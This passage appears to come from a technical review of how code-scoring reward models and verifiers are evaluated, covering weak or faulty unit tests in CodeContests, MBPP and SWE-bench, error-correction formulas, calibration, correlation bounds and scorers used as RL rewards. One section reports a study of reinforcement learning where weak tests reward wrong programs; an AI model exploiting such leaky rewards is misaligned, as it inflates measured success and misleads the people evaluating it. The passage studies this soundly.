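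This is because the problems left after several failures are mostly hard. The researchers illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B. It treats 58% of the problems as easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program per attempt, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept a quarter of the wrong programs. The table tracks the problems on which all earlier attempts failed the tests.

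| Attempt | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Wrong share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 16% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 18.6% | 42% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 21.2% | 58% |

If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the user should stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, the user should stop after one, and if it does more than about five times as much, the user should not use this generator at all. With unlimited attempts and no penalty for wrong programs, the model solves 72% of the problems, and the user receives a wrong program for the other 28%.

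Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics with human graders. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, they grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker had accepted one answer and rejected another. Experts judged a sample of the accepted answers and found 28% wrong on problems that needed two attempts, 35% on those that needed three or four, and 49% on those that needed five to eight. The trend was the same with two LLM judges, but one marked only about half as many answers wrong as the experts did and the other about a quarter, so an LLM judge would have been a poor way to catch the checker's mistakes.

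The best number of attempts varies widely between generators. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply with more attempts. For the Code Llama and Command models it rose slowly, and more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was small. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. The curves were almost flat for GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested, because it solved most of the problems on the first attempt and had little to gain from more.

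## When the unit tests are wrong

Stroebl and colleagues needed a second, much larger set of tests for the same problems to tell which accepted programs were wrong. Most checks of a scorer use only one set, so errors in it can distort both how often the top-scored program appears to fail and the best-versus-worst gap. Audits have found such errors in all the main benchmarks these checks use.

### Wrong programs that pass

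Li and colleagues ran into this problem when they built CodeContests for AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for contest programming. They took 50 problems whose tests a 1-billion-parameter model had passed and examined one accepted program for each by hand. They did the same for two older collections.

| Collection | Tests per problem | Samples per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
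| HumanEval | 7.8 | 200 | 30% | not measured |
| APPS | 21.0 | 10,000 | 60% | 70% |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final version | 203.7 | 1,000,000 | 4% | 46% |

To reduce the rate from 62% to 4%, the researchers made new tests by slightly changing existing inputs, such as adding one to a number or swapping two characters. They kept a changed input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output for it. They also dropped problems that still had too few tests, or whose tests all had the same answer. The 4% is two wrong programs out of 50 accepted ones, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Another 42% of the accepted programs gave the right answers but were too slow for the contest's limits.

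These rates are shares of the accepted programs, not of the wrong ones. If 1% of the candidates were correct and all of those passed, letting through only 1.6% of the wrong programs would mean that 62% of the accepted programs were wrong. For that share to fall to 4%, the tests could let through only about one wrong program in 2,400.

Weak tests tend to inflate pass@k more than pass@1 on hard problems, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a false pass. When the only program in a pool that passes is a false pass, the evaluation also records a selection error unless the scorer ranks that incorrect program first.

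Larger test sets have exposed many false passes on easy problems too. EvalPlus, the project behind HumanEval Plus and MBPP Plus, expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the expansion lowered models' pass@k by as much as 28.9%. On *OJBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of harder contest problems, adding tests lowered the pass rate of every model plotted, including stronger models such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

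False passes cluster on certain problems. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) used 540 problems from HumanEval and MBPP, each with a visible and a hidden set of tests. Of 1,020 programs that passed the visible tests, 110 failed the hidden ones, and these came from only 56 problems.

Even the official tests for programming contests miss some bugs. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), AI agents wrote new tests for contest problems and ran them on 20,375 submissions that had passed the official tests. One agent's tests revealed bugs in 589 of them (2.9%), and the combined tests of five systems revealed bugs in at least 906.

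Sometimes the tests never run. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* examined a released benchmark whose code defined the MBPP tests inside a function but never called it. Every program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. Once the researchers called the function, none of the buggy programs passed. Running the tests on a few programs with known bugs would have revealed the mistake in minutes.

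### Correct programs that fail

The opposite error, rejecting correct programs, is common in CodeContests. Brown and colleagues ran its tests on the solutions it lists as correct. For 35 of the 122 test problems with Python solutions, the tests rejected at least one of those solutions. Some of these problems allow several right answers, but the tests accept only one. Others have test inputs that break the problem's rules, such as a zero where the description specifies a positive number, and correct programs can handle such inputs differently.

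Many of the invalid inputs come from the same random changes that Li and colleagues used to catch wrong programs. Thirty correct solutions can agree on the output for an invalid input while another correct solution crashes on it. *CodeHacker* (2026) checked 2,000 problems and found that only 71.4% of the CodeContests test inputs obeyed the rules.

*GVS5H* (2026) describes two similar faults in LiveCodeBench. For some problems with several valid answers, the benchmark compares a program's output with a single stored answer. It also replaces the normal input channel with an imitation that some correct programs can't use. Fixing these faults changed some models' scores more than others. The input fix left Claude Fable 5's scores unchanged because its programs never relied on the affected feature. A scorer could therefore gain or lose on this benchmark by preferring a particular way of reading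 input, which doesn't affect whether the algorithm is right.

In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, the MBPP prompts left out the function names, so a correct function with another name failed. This had a much larger effect. Qwen-2.5-7B's pass@128 on 257 MBPP problems was 12.45% with the original prompts and 79.38% after the researcher added the names and generated new answers. If a scorer had ranked the original answers, the mixed problems would have included many where some candidates happened to guess the right name. The best-worst gap would then partly have measured whether the scorer could also guess the name.

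Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, have "flaky" tests, which can give different results for the same program. Even the official fix occasionally failed some of these tests. In two tasks, the official fix sorts the items of a Python set, which has no fixed order. A patch that leaves them unsorted passes only when the items happen to be in the expected order. Running the tests several times would expose these cases.

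### Both errors in SWE-bench

The tests for each SWE-bench task come from a real software project, whose developers wrote them to check their own fix. The developers did not need to anticipate every other correct fix or every incorrect one.

Estimates of how many passing patches are wrong depend on how thoroughly researchers test them. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises an earlier study of three systems, which found that 7.8% of the passing patches on SWE-bench Verified were incorrect. *SWE-ABS* (2026) tested patches more aggressively. It wrote tests for code that a patch affects but the existing tests never reach. It then generated plausible wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and wrote further tests to reject them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed, or about 20%. All of the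 top 30 entries on the leaderboard changed rank, as *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) notes. If one scorer leads another by only a point or two on this benchmark, better tests might change that ranking too.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) reports a still higher rate. An AI auditor tried to write a test that the official fix passed and the model's patch failed, and it succeeded for 26.8% of the patches that had passed every original test. But a patch can differ from the official fix without being wrong, for example by wording an error message differently when the task doesn't specify the wording. When the *SWE-ABS* researchers inspected all 500 tasks, they found 53 with new tests that depended on particular behavior of the official fix, and they revised or removed those tests before reporting the 20%.

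The original tests can also be too narrow. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks, and 35.5% of the tasks had tests that required implementation details a correct patch need not have. Because the audited tasks were hard for a strong model, the rates for the whole benchmark are probably lower. Even if the other 362 tasks had no faults, about 10% of the benchmark's 500 tasks would have tests that are too narrow.

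Newer benchmarks have these faults too. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% are broken. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* reports that a corrected version of the benchmark revised 102 tasks, 75 of them because their tests were too narrow.

### Correcting the pass rate and the gap

If the error rates of the tests are known, a researcher can correct for them. Suppose the tests pass a share $a$ of wrong programs and fail a share $b$ of correct ones. If a share $c$ of the top-scored programs is really correct, the observed pass rate is

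$$\text{observed} = (1-b)\,c + a\,(1-c)$$

The first term counts correct programs that pass, and the second counts wrong programs that pass. Solving for $c$ gives

$$c = \frac{\text{observed} - a}{1-a-b}$$

The same formula applies to the bottom-scored programs. Subtracting one from the other cancels the $a$ in the numerator, so

$$\text{true gap} = \frac{\text{observed gap}}{1-a-b}$$

Here are the results for tests that pass 40% of wrong programs and fail 2% of correct ones:

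| | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Top-scored programs correct | 80% | 69% |
| Bottom-scored programs correct | 50% | 17% |
| Best-worst gap | 30 points | 52 points |

These tests make the top-scored programs look more reliable than they are, with a measured failure rate of 20% when the true rate is 31%. They also make the scorer look worse at ranking than it is, because many of the wrong programs it scores lowest pass the tests, which narrows the measured gap between the best- and worst-scored programs.

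The divisor $1-a-b$ is Youden's index, which Gupta and Joshi use to describe how much a faulty check weakens a training signal. It is 1 for perfect tests and 0 for tests that pass wrong programs as often as correct ones. Dividing by it magnifies random error. With 164 problems, an observed pass rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 6 points, which becomes almost 11 after the correction. Errors in $a$ also change the corrected accuracy, which would be 74% if the tests passed 30% of wrong programs instead of 40%, and 62% if they passed 50%.

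A researcher can estimate $a$ and $b$ by running the tests on programs whose correctness is already known. *CodeContests+* (2025), a revised version of CodeContests, sampled up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions per problem. The true positive rate is the share of correct submissions that pass, or $1-b$, and the true negative rate is the share of incorrect submissions that fail, or $1-a$. On the original CodeContests tests, after removing invalid inputs, *CodeHacker* measured a true positive rate of 98.96% and a true negative rate of 76.33%, so $b$ is about 1% and $a$ is about 24%.

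Using those numbers on a different set of programs can give impossible results. Orlanski and colleagues' scorer put a passing program first on 6.34% of the CodeContests problems. With an $a$ of 24%, the formula gives a true accuracy of −23%. That $a$ is too high here, partly because the 165 problems they used have more tests than most of the 2,000 that *CodeHacker* checked, and partly because people's rejected contest submissions are often nearly right, while a small model's wrong programs usually fail at once. The value of $a$ depends on the wrong programs as much as on the tests, so a researcher has to estimate it from programs like the ones the scorer ranks.

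### When the correction fails

The formula for the gap assumes that tests make mistakes at the same rate on top-scored and bottom-scored programs. This is often unlikely, and the table shows what happens when it's false. The first three rows describe a scorer for which 60% of top-scored programs and 30% of bottom-scored programs are correct. The last row describes a scorer that can't tell correct programs from wrong ones, so 50% of both groups are correct. In all four rows, the tests reject 2% of correct programs.

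| Wrong programs that pass, top | Wrong programs that pass, bottom | True gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 30 points | 17 points |
| 60% | 20% | 30 points | 39 points |
| 20% | 60% | 30 points | −5 points |
| 60% | 20% | 0 | 20 points |

The scorer in the last row only sorts wrong programs by whether they pass weak tests, yet its observed gap is larger than that of the scorer in the first row. A real scorer could easily behave a little like this. The scorers of Inala and colleagues were better at avoiding crashes than at picking correct programs. A program that crashes on ordinary input fails almost any test, while one that mishandles only an empty list may pass a weak suite. A scorer that ranks crashing programs last therefore leaves more false passes among the wrong programs at the top.

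The third row could describe a careful judge that looks for rare inputs. It would give low scores to incorrect programs that pass weak tests, such as the MBPP solution that deletes every occurrence of a character.

The correction also fails if a scorer does better on well-tested problems than on badly tested ones. Suppose half the problems have tests that pass no wrong programs and half have tests that pass 80% of them, so $a$ averages 40%. A scorer that picks a correct program on every well-tested problem and a wrong one on every badly tested problem has a true accuracy of 50%. Its observed pass rate is 89%, and the formula corrects this only to 84%. Since false passes cluster on certain problems, estimating $a$ separately for groups of problems is safer than using one average.

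### Training on the tests that measure success

A scorer may also learn to miss the same bugs as the tests that labelled its training data. Random labelling errors tend to average out, but a weak test suite passes the same wrong program every time. If the training pairs rank that program above other wrong programs, minimizing the loss trains the scorer to rate it highly.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how often such false passes earn a reward during reinforcement learning. Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to write code, not to score it, using the same 250 MBPP tasks. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about 105 extra tests per task from MBPP Plus. Zhang fixed the main comparisons in advance and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

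Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model before training it. Of those that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extra ones. These false passes were a good predictor of where more would occur during training. On the 77 tasks with at least one false pass in the initial sample, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173 tasks. In about 12% of the groups with at least one rewarded program, every rewarded program failed the extra tests. A scorer trained on pairs from those groups would have only suspect programs as its examples of correct code.

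The version trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than the other version. But on new problems scored with the extra tests, it was 0.20 points behind, within the margin of error. The share of false passes among rewarded programs didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake. The weak tests inflated the measured success without detectably harming the model, at least at this model size and over 400 training steps.

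This is only partly reassuring about scorers. The generator had to happen to generate a wrong program before it could earn a reward for it, whereas a scorer's training data presents such programs as examples of good code. The study did not measure what a scorer would learn from them. If it did learn to favor them, evaluating it with tests from the same source would not reveal the fault, because those tests would pass the same wrong programs.

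### Stronger tests and a hand audit

The tests used to evaluate a scorer should therefore be stronger than the ones that labelled its training data, and preferably come from another source. If the tests err equally often on top-scored and bottom-scored programs, stronger tests make $1-a-b$ larger, so the observed gap should be wider than under the labelling tests. If it is narrower, one likely reason is that many of the wrong programs at the top passed only because the labelling tests were weak.

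For weak generators, the number of tests matters more than which tests are used. Orlanski and colleagues filtered CodeContests programs with random subsets of the tests. For a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, their "false positive rate", the share of passing programs that were wrong, was 86.3% with one test and 60.1% with ten. The choice of tests changed the rate by only a few percentage points, and they conclude that incorrect model-written code tends to fail on most inputs rather than on a few special ones.

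That finding may not hold for stronger generators, whose mistakes are more likely to involve rare inputs. More tests can also mean more faulty tests. *CodeContests-O* (2026) reports that enlarging the *CodeContests+* test sets three- or fivefold raised the share of incorrect programs they rejected to 89.35%, but made them less reliable at accepting correct programs. The basic version of *CodeContests+* was more accurate than the original collection with a quarter as many tests. For *AetherCode* (2025), a collection of problems from major contests, experts reviewed and added to the automatically generated tests until the tests classified every collected solution correctly. That result applies only to the collected solutions, and a new model can make mistakes that none of them contain.

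A hand audit of the top-scored programs avoids the assumption that the tests err equally often everywhere. If a share $s$ of those programs passes, and the audit finds that a share $u$ of the passing ones is wrong and a share $v$ of the failing ones is correct, then

$$\text{true accuracy} = s(1-u) + (1-s)v$$

With an observed pass rate of 80%, a $u$ of 15% and a $v$ of 7%, the true accuracy is about 69%. The researcher can do the same calculation for the bottom-scored programs and subtract to get the gap. If the audit covered a random sample of 50 passing programs, the uncertainty in $u$ alone would give the accuracy estimate a margin of error of about 8 points either way, but using the audit is still less risky than taking $a$ from another study.

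The most useful programs to read are high-scored ones that fail and low-scored ones that pass, because a bad test is most likely to be found where the scorer and the tests disagree. But these disagreements alone aren't enough to estimate $u$ and $v$, because they exclude wrong programs that score high and pass. The audit also needs a random sample of the programs on which the scorer and the tests agree.

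Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong, with an interval of 36.4% to 60.5%. Most of the others failed because of problems with the extra tests, which rejected correct code, used inputs that the task didn't allow, required a different convention or ran into time limits. Counting every failure on the extra tests as a bug would have roughly doubled the number of programs judged wrong.

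The audit needed several attempts. In an early check of 24 programs, eight verdicts depended on faults in the tests. In the next check, evidence overturned the verdicts on six of 20 programs that the auditors had marked as definitely wrong. Zhang then wrote explicit rules for each task and applied them to every program. As the rules improved, the share of programs confirmed wrong fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and then to 47.57%.

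## What a good result does and does not show about a scorer

Even when a hand audit has confirmed the test results, a large best-worst gap and few selection errors show only how well one scorer ranks one generator's programs for one set of problems. Readers usually want to know more, such as whether the scorer will work on their own code or whether they could train a model with it.

### New problems and other generators

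A small benchmark is weak evidence about new problems, even ones from the same source. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, gives a formula for how many problems are enough. Suppose a scorer has a selection error of $s$ on $T$ randomly drawn problems. A researcher can conclude with 95% confidence that the selection error on new problems is at most some larger limit $\varepsilon$ if

$$T \ge \frac{2\varepsilon \ln 20}{(\varepsilon - s)^2}$$

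For a limit of five percentage points, 120 problems are enough if the scorer made no selection errors, and 333 are enough if it made them on 2% of the problems. HumanEval's 164 problems are enough only if the scorer made at most one selection error. The formula is conservative, so a less conservative one might require fewer problems.

Benchmarks are rarely random samples of what users ask for, and they may be in the scorer's training data. HumanEval and MBPP have been public since 2021, so the language model underlying a newer scorer was probably trained on solutions to them. A scorer that recognises a published solution can rank it first without working out whether it is correct, but recognition won't help it rank programs for a company's private code.

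In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern about benchmarks for reward models, many of which reuse prompts from the benchmarks on which developers later test the finished language model. To avoid this, Malik and colleagues took about 70% of their prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. They also compared reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 with scores on the original RewardBench. The scores agreed less closely for other developers' models than for Malik and colleagues' own, a possible sign that some developers had tuned their models to the older benchmark.

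A researcher can compare a scorer's results on LiveCodeBench problems released before and after its training data ends. A smaller gap on the newer problems could mean the scorer had memorized the older ones, but the newer problems might also be harder. Running a second scorer with a different cutoff date on the same pools would help separate the two explanations.

A new generator changes the programs even if the problems stay the same. Zhu and colleagues tested CodeScaler on eight candidates per problem from Qwen3-8B, using the HumanEval problems in five programming languages. Choosing the top-scored program raised the pass rate in every language, by between 1.2 points in JavaScript and 8.0 points in Java. But the general-purpose Skywork model from which they trained CodeScaler tied with it in JavaScript and was at most 1.9 points behind in the other languages, or about three problems out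 of 164. So most of CodeScaler's ability to pick better programs in this test predates its extra training on code.

Larger pools can also expose a scorer's weaknesses. Shum and colleagues trained scorers on different amounts of data. As the pool grew to 32 attempts, scorers trained on fewer than 5,000 examples sometimes chose worse, while those trained on more than 20,000 generally chose better. According to the researchers, a larger pool is more likely to contain an attempt unlike anything in the training data, and one mistaken high score is enough to make the scorer choose a bad attempt.

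A scorer's results also depend on how the problems were filtered. Gui and colleagues used PPE, a collection of 32-answer pools that Frick, Li and colleagues introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). To build it, Frick's team sampled answers from four language models and, with a few exceptions, dropped problems on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct. Every remaining problem has both correct and incorrect answers, so the ceiling on the best-worst gap is 100 points, and every failure of the top-scored answer is a selection error. Real users also have problems that the generator never solves and problems that it almost always solves, so their failure rate could be higher or lower than the one measured on PPE.

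When a pool mixes programs from several generators, a scorer may also favor programs from its own base model or related models. Malik and colleagues found a slight preference of this kind when reward models scored answers from eight language models to 977 chat prompts. The preference remained when they compared reward models trained on the same data. It could lead a scorer to rank a wrong program from a related model above a correct one from an unrelated model. The experiment used chat, so the size of the effect for code is unknown.

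### Calibration and rejecting every candidate

A user cannot tell from the best-worst gap or the top-scored failure rate whether the top-scored program is good enough to run at all, because both depend only on the order within each pool.

A scorer is calibrated if its scores match the observed share of correct programs, so that 80% of programs scoring 0.8 are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts programs into groups with similar scores and computes

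$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\,\left|\,\bar{s}_g - c_g\,\right|$$

where $n_g$ of the $n$ programs fall in group $g$, $\bar{s}_g$ is their average score and $c_g$ is the share that is correct. Suppose half the programs score 0.9 but only 60% of those are correct, and the other half score 0.2 and 20% of those are correct. The ECE is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.15.

Shum and colleagues designed their scorer's output to work as a probability. The scorer reads an attempt and answers YES or NO. If $\ell_y$ and $\ell_n$ are the log probabilities of the two answers, the score is

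$$r = \frac{e^{\ell_y}}{e^{\ell_y}+e^{\ell_n}}$$

Five versions of the scorer, trained on the same amount of data but with different ratios of successful to failed attempts, each chose among 32 attempts per task by two Qwen3-Coder models.

| Successes to failures in training | Flash: ECE | Flash: top-scored passes | Max: ECE | Max: top-scored passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.080 | 62.0% | 0.121 | 71.0% |
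| 1:1 | 0.132 | 60.8% | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.235 | 61.0% | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.185 | 61.6% | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.349 | 60.2% | 0.541 | 70.6% |

How well a scorer chooses programs does not show how well calibrated its scores are. Across versions of the scorer, the pass rate of the top-scored attempt varies by less than 2.5 points for each model, while the expected calibration error (ECE) varies more than fourfold. The version that chose best for Max had an ECE of 0.299, meaning its scores differed from actual pass rates by about 30 points on average.

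Every version was also less well calibrated on attempts by Max, the stronger model. This is probably because a scorer trained on eight failures for every success learns to give low scores, while 67% of Max's attempts succeed. If the scorer gave every attempt a score of 1/9, the ECE would be about 0.41 for Flash and 0.56 for Max, not far from the measured 0.349 and 0.541. A developer can use a few hundred tested programs to correct the scores without changing their order, but a new generator may require a new correction.

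Good calibration doesn't guarantee good selection either. A scorer that gave every candidate the pass rate of its problem would have an ECE of zero, but the candidates in each pool would tie, so the choice among them would be random.

When every candidate is wrong, the right decision is to reject them all, but a scorer that ranks candidates well may not be able to identify these cases. Suppose the pool contains a correct program on 60 of 100 problems, and two scorers rank a correct program first on all 60. Both have a top-scored failure rate of 40% and no selection errors. The first scorer's highest score is always above 0.7 when the pool contains a correct program and below 0.3 when it does not, so a minimum score of 0.5 would give its user 60 working programs and no broken ones. The second scorer's highest scores have the same distribution whether or not the pool contains a correct program,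 so about 40% of the programs it returns will be broken, whatever the minimum. To distinguish these scorers, a researcher has to raise the minimum score in steps and report the share of problems that still get a program and the failure rate among those programs.

### What a high correlation allows

Many studies summarise a scorer with one correlation between its scores and the test results. Viola examines how bad a scorer's choices could be when only that correlation is known, measuring this by regret, which is the success rate of the best available choices minus that of the scorer's choices. For programs that either pass or fail, regret is the selection error.

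Viola finds the largest regret that any scorer with a given correlation could have. For pools of $K$ candidates, with $K$ at least 3, the correlation guarantees nothing unless it is above

$$\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{2\left(\sqrt{2K-1}-\sqrt{K-1}\right)^2}}$$

| Candidates per pool | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation needed for any guarantee | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.954 | 0.985 |

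A scorer can have a correlation of about 0.954 with test results and still give its top score to a wrong program on every problem, even when each problem has a correct program to choose. Suppose there are 100 problems with 32 programs each. On 40 easy problems, 31 of the programs are correct, and on 60 hard problems only one is. On each easy problem, the scorer gives the correct programs about 0.97 and the wrong one slightly more. On each hard problem, it gives the correct program 0.5, one wrong program slightly more, and the rest 0. The correlation is high because most of the 3,200 scores are close to the test results.

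The correlation is high mainly because the scorer separates easy problems from hard ones. Pooled AUROC can be high for the same reason. Just above the threshold, the guarantee is still weak. With 32 candidates, guaranteeing a regret of at most five points would require a correlation of about 0.9999.

Viola also analysed real PPE scores from 14 scorers, including one that used only answer length, on five collections of problems. The highest pooled correlation was 0.473, less than half the 0.954 needed for any guarantee. In 30 of the 70 combinations of scorer and collection, the scorer did worse than a rule that always returned the same numbered sample, such as the 17th answer to every question. Viola picked the best number for this rule after seeing the results.

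This rule is harder to beat than a random pick. Always choosing the same sample number amounts to picking at random, but this rule uses whichever of the 32 numbers happened to do best. With about 500 problems, the luckiest of 32 would typically beat the average by about four percentage points. A scorer that did worse than this rule may therefore still have been a few points better than random. The result shows that many of these scorers added little, but it doesn't show that 30 of them were harmful.

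The main objection to Viola's bounds is that they describe the worst possible scorer. Real scorers' errors are seldom as damaging as they could be, and Viola acknowledges that many of the scorers the bounds allow for would never exist. In a simple model with random errors, the actual regret was far below the guarantee and fell much faster as the errors shrank. If a scorer's correlation is below 0.954, readers therefore need other evidence that it chooses well, but the correlation is not evidence that it chooses badly.

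Pairwise accuracy, the share of correct-incorrect pairs that a scorer puts in the right order, provides some of that evidence. Viola ranked the PPE scorers by pooled correlation and by pairwise accuracy, then compared each ranking with the ranking by regret. The median agreement, measured by Kendall's $\tau$, was 0.64 for pooled correlation and 0.86 for pairwise accuracy. Ignoring ties, pooled correlation therefore ordered about 82% of pairs of scorers the same way as regret, and pairwise accuracy about 93%. Some of this agreement comes from using the same answers for both rankings, so it might be weaker on new problems.

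High pairwise accuracy doesn't guarantee a correct top choice in a large pool either, because a scorer can order nearly every pair correctly and still rank a wrong program first. A researcher who has run the tests on every candidate can calculate the selection error directly from the results, without relying on any of these statistics.

### Choosing a scorer from benchmark results

Developers often use a benchmark to choose a reward model. For three such benchmarks, the creators checked whether reward models that scored high on the benchmark gave better results in use. The intervals in the table are approximate and treat every data point as independent.

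| Benchmark | Data points | Compared with | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE | 9 reward models | Human votes on trained models | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| RM-Bench | Apparently 12, from 4 reward models | Test scores of trained models | 0.55 | −0.03 to 0.85 |
| RewardBench 2 | 113 reward models | Quality of the top-scored of 16 answers | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

RewardBench 2 has the strongest evidence of the three and is the only one compared directly with best-of-k selection. Each question has one right answer and three wrong ones, except in one section where several answers are right. Malik and colleagues then had each reward model choose among 16 answers by one generator on seven other benchmarks. Only one of these, HumanEval Plus, consists of programming problems. RewardBench 2 has no coding section, but its mathematics section predicted results on code well. The 113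 reward models varied widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation (the extreme-groups effect), and many shared a base model or training data. The correlation among a few leading models could be much lower.

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) compared the results of four reward models on mathematics, code and safety with those of language models that other researchers had trained with them. They describe the correlation as strong in the abstract, but its confidence interval includes zero. The reported p-value of 0.07 is consistent with 12 data points, one for each reward model in each subject. The three points from each reward model are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

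RM-Bench is more informative about how the reward models fail. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect answers to 228 coding problems, then made three versions of each answer: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The best reward model preferred the correct answer in 59.4% of code comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The reward model with the highest overall score did so only 30.7% of the time when the incorrect answer had the more elaborate style. Newer models did better on the code section in tests by Zhu and colleagues, where a later Skywork model scored 73.6% and CodeScaler 76.9%.

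For PPE, Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B and collected 12,190 votes from people who compared the versions' answers without knowing which was which. This is a realistic test of a chatbot, but the votes don't measure whether programs pass tests. InternLM2-7B put only 44% of correct-incorrect pairs from MBPP Plus in the right order, yet the model trained with it came third of the nine in the votes. The researchers also compared many measures to find the best predictors, so the correlation would probably be somewhat lower than 0.77 for a new set of reward models.

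The MBPP Plus results show why tests of scorers should include simple baselines. In Frick and colleagues' main comparison, a baseline that preferred the longer answer ordered 31% of pairs correctly. If ties are rare, preferring the shorter answer would be right about 69% of the time, more often than all but one of the 15 other entries. The best reward model reached 74%, and Claude 3.5 as a judge reached 54%. A preference for longer answers may partly explain why some reward models did worse than a random pick on the same collection in Gui and colleagues' tests.

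### Scores as training rewards

A scorer that picks good programs may still provide poor rewards for reinforcement learning, because training can use every score in a group of sampled programs, while selection depends only on which program scores highest. GRPO, which Zhu and colleagues used, usually subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes programs with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

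The table shows two scorers that rate the same four programs, of which only A is correct.

| Program | First scorer's score | Effect in training | Second scorer's score | Effect in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 5 | +1.73 | 5 | +1.02 |
| B (wrong) | 0 | −0.58 | 4.9 | +0.98 |
| C (wrong) | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |
| D (wrong) | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |

Both scorers put the correct program first and a wrong one last, so they have the same best-worst gap and no selection errors. But training with the second scorer encourages program B almost as strongly as program A. Adding 100 to all four scores would change nothing, so with this method the spacing of scores within a group matters more than whether they are comparable across problems.

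Shum and colleagues saw a large difference of this kind when they used their two early scorers, which were about equally good at selection, as training rewards. Training improved steadily with the first scorer but became unstable and collapsed with the second, so being equally good at selection doesn't ensure that scorers work equally well as rewards. The first scorer had a higher AUROC and an ECE about a third as large. Shum and colleagues attribute the collapse to both differences, but a comparison of two scorers can't show which one mattered. Training with their final scorer, SWE-RM, gave a success rate on SWE-bench Verified three points higher than training on test results did.

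Zhu and colleagues found that a scorer can be better than another at selecting programs but worse as a training reward. They used several scorers to choose among eight programs by ReasonFlux-Coder-7B, and separately used the same scorers as rewards to train Qwen3-8B-Base. All figures in the table are averages over the same four collections of problems. Qwen3-8B-Base solved 24.96% of the problems before training, and training with test results as the reward raised this to 37.01%.

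| Scorer | Top-scored of 8 passes | Trained model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 41.17% | 29.33% |
| AceCodeRM, 7 billion | 40.48% | 33.19% |
| CodeScaler, 1.7 billion | 38.16% | 35.40% |
| CodeScaler, 4 billion | 39.82% | 37.20% |
| CodeScaler, 8 billion | 44.15% | 38.56% |

The smallest CodeScaler was three points worse than Skywork at selection, but the model trained with it was six points better than the one trained with Skywork. Across the five scorers, the correlation between selection and training results is only about 0.2. It drops to about 0.1 if the selection figure for the largest CodeScaler is 42.88%, as another table in the paper reports.

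The comparison wasn't entirely fair to Skywork. CodeScaler's training runs gave zero reward to code that didn't parse and kept all other rewards positive, while the Skywork run in the table had neither safeguard. When Zhu and colleagues trained a model using Skywork with both safeguards, it averaged 32.0% on the four collections. The safeguards therefore account for 2.7 points of the smallest CodeScaler's 6.1-point lead.

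CodeScaler had another advantage in reinforcement learning, because its training pairs came from Qwen3-8B-Base's attempts at the same 24,000 problems that Zhu and colleagues used for these runs. It was therefore scoring programs from a generator it had been trained on, for problems it had been trained on, whereas both were new in the selection test. This could explain much of why a small scorer did relatively well in training. On two other collections of training problems, the largest CodeScaler also produced better models than test results did, by 1.7 and 0.6 points, so its usefulness wasn't limited to problems from its own training data. But those collections had automatically generated tests, which are easier to outperform, and Zhu and colleagues didn't report the same check for the smallest version.

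In longer training on 44,000 problems, the run with Skywork collapsed as responses became extremely long, and the model trained with AceCodeRM got steadily worse. Training with the largest CodeScaler remained stable, and the model reached 39.60%. Skywork and AceCodeRM had both been within a few points of CodeScaler at selecting programs.

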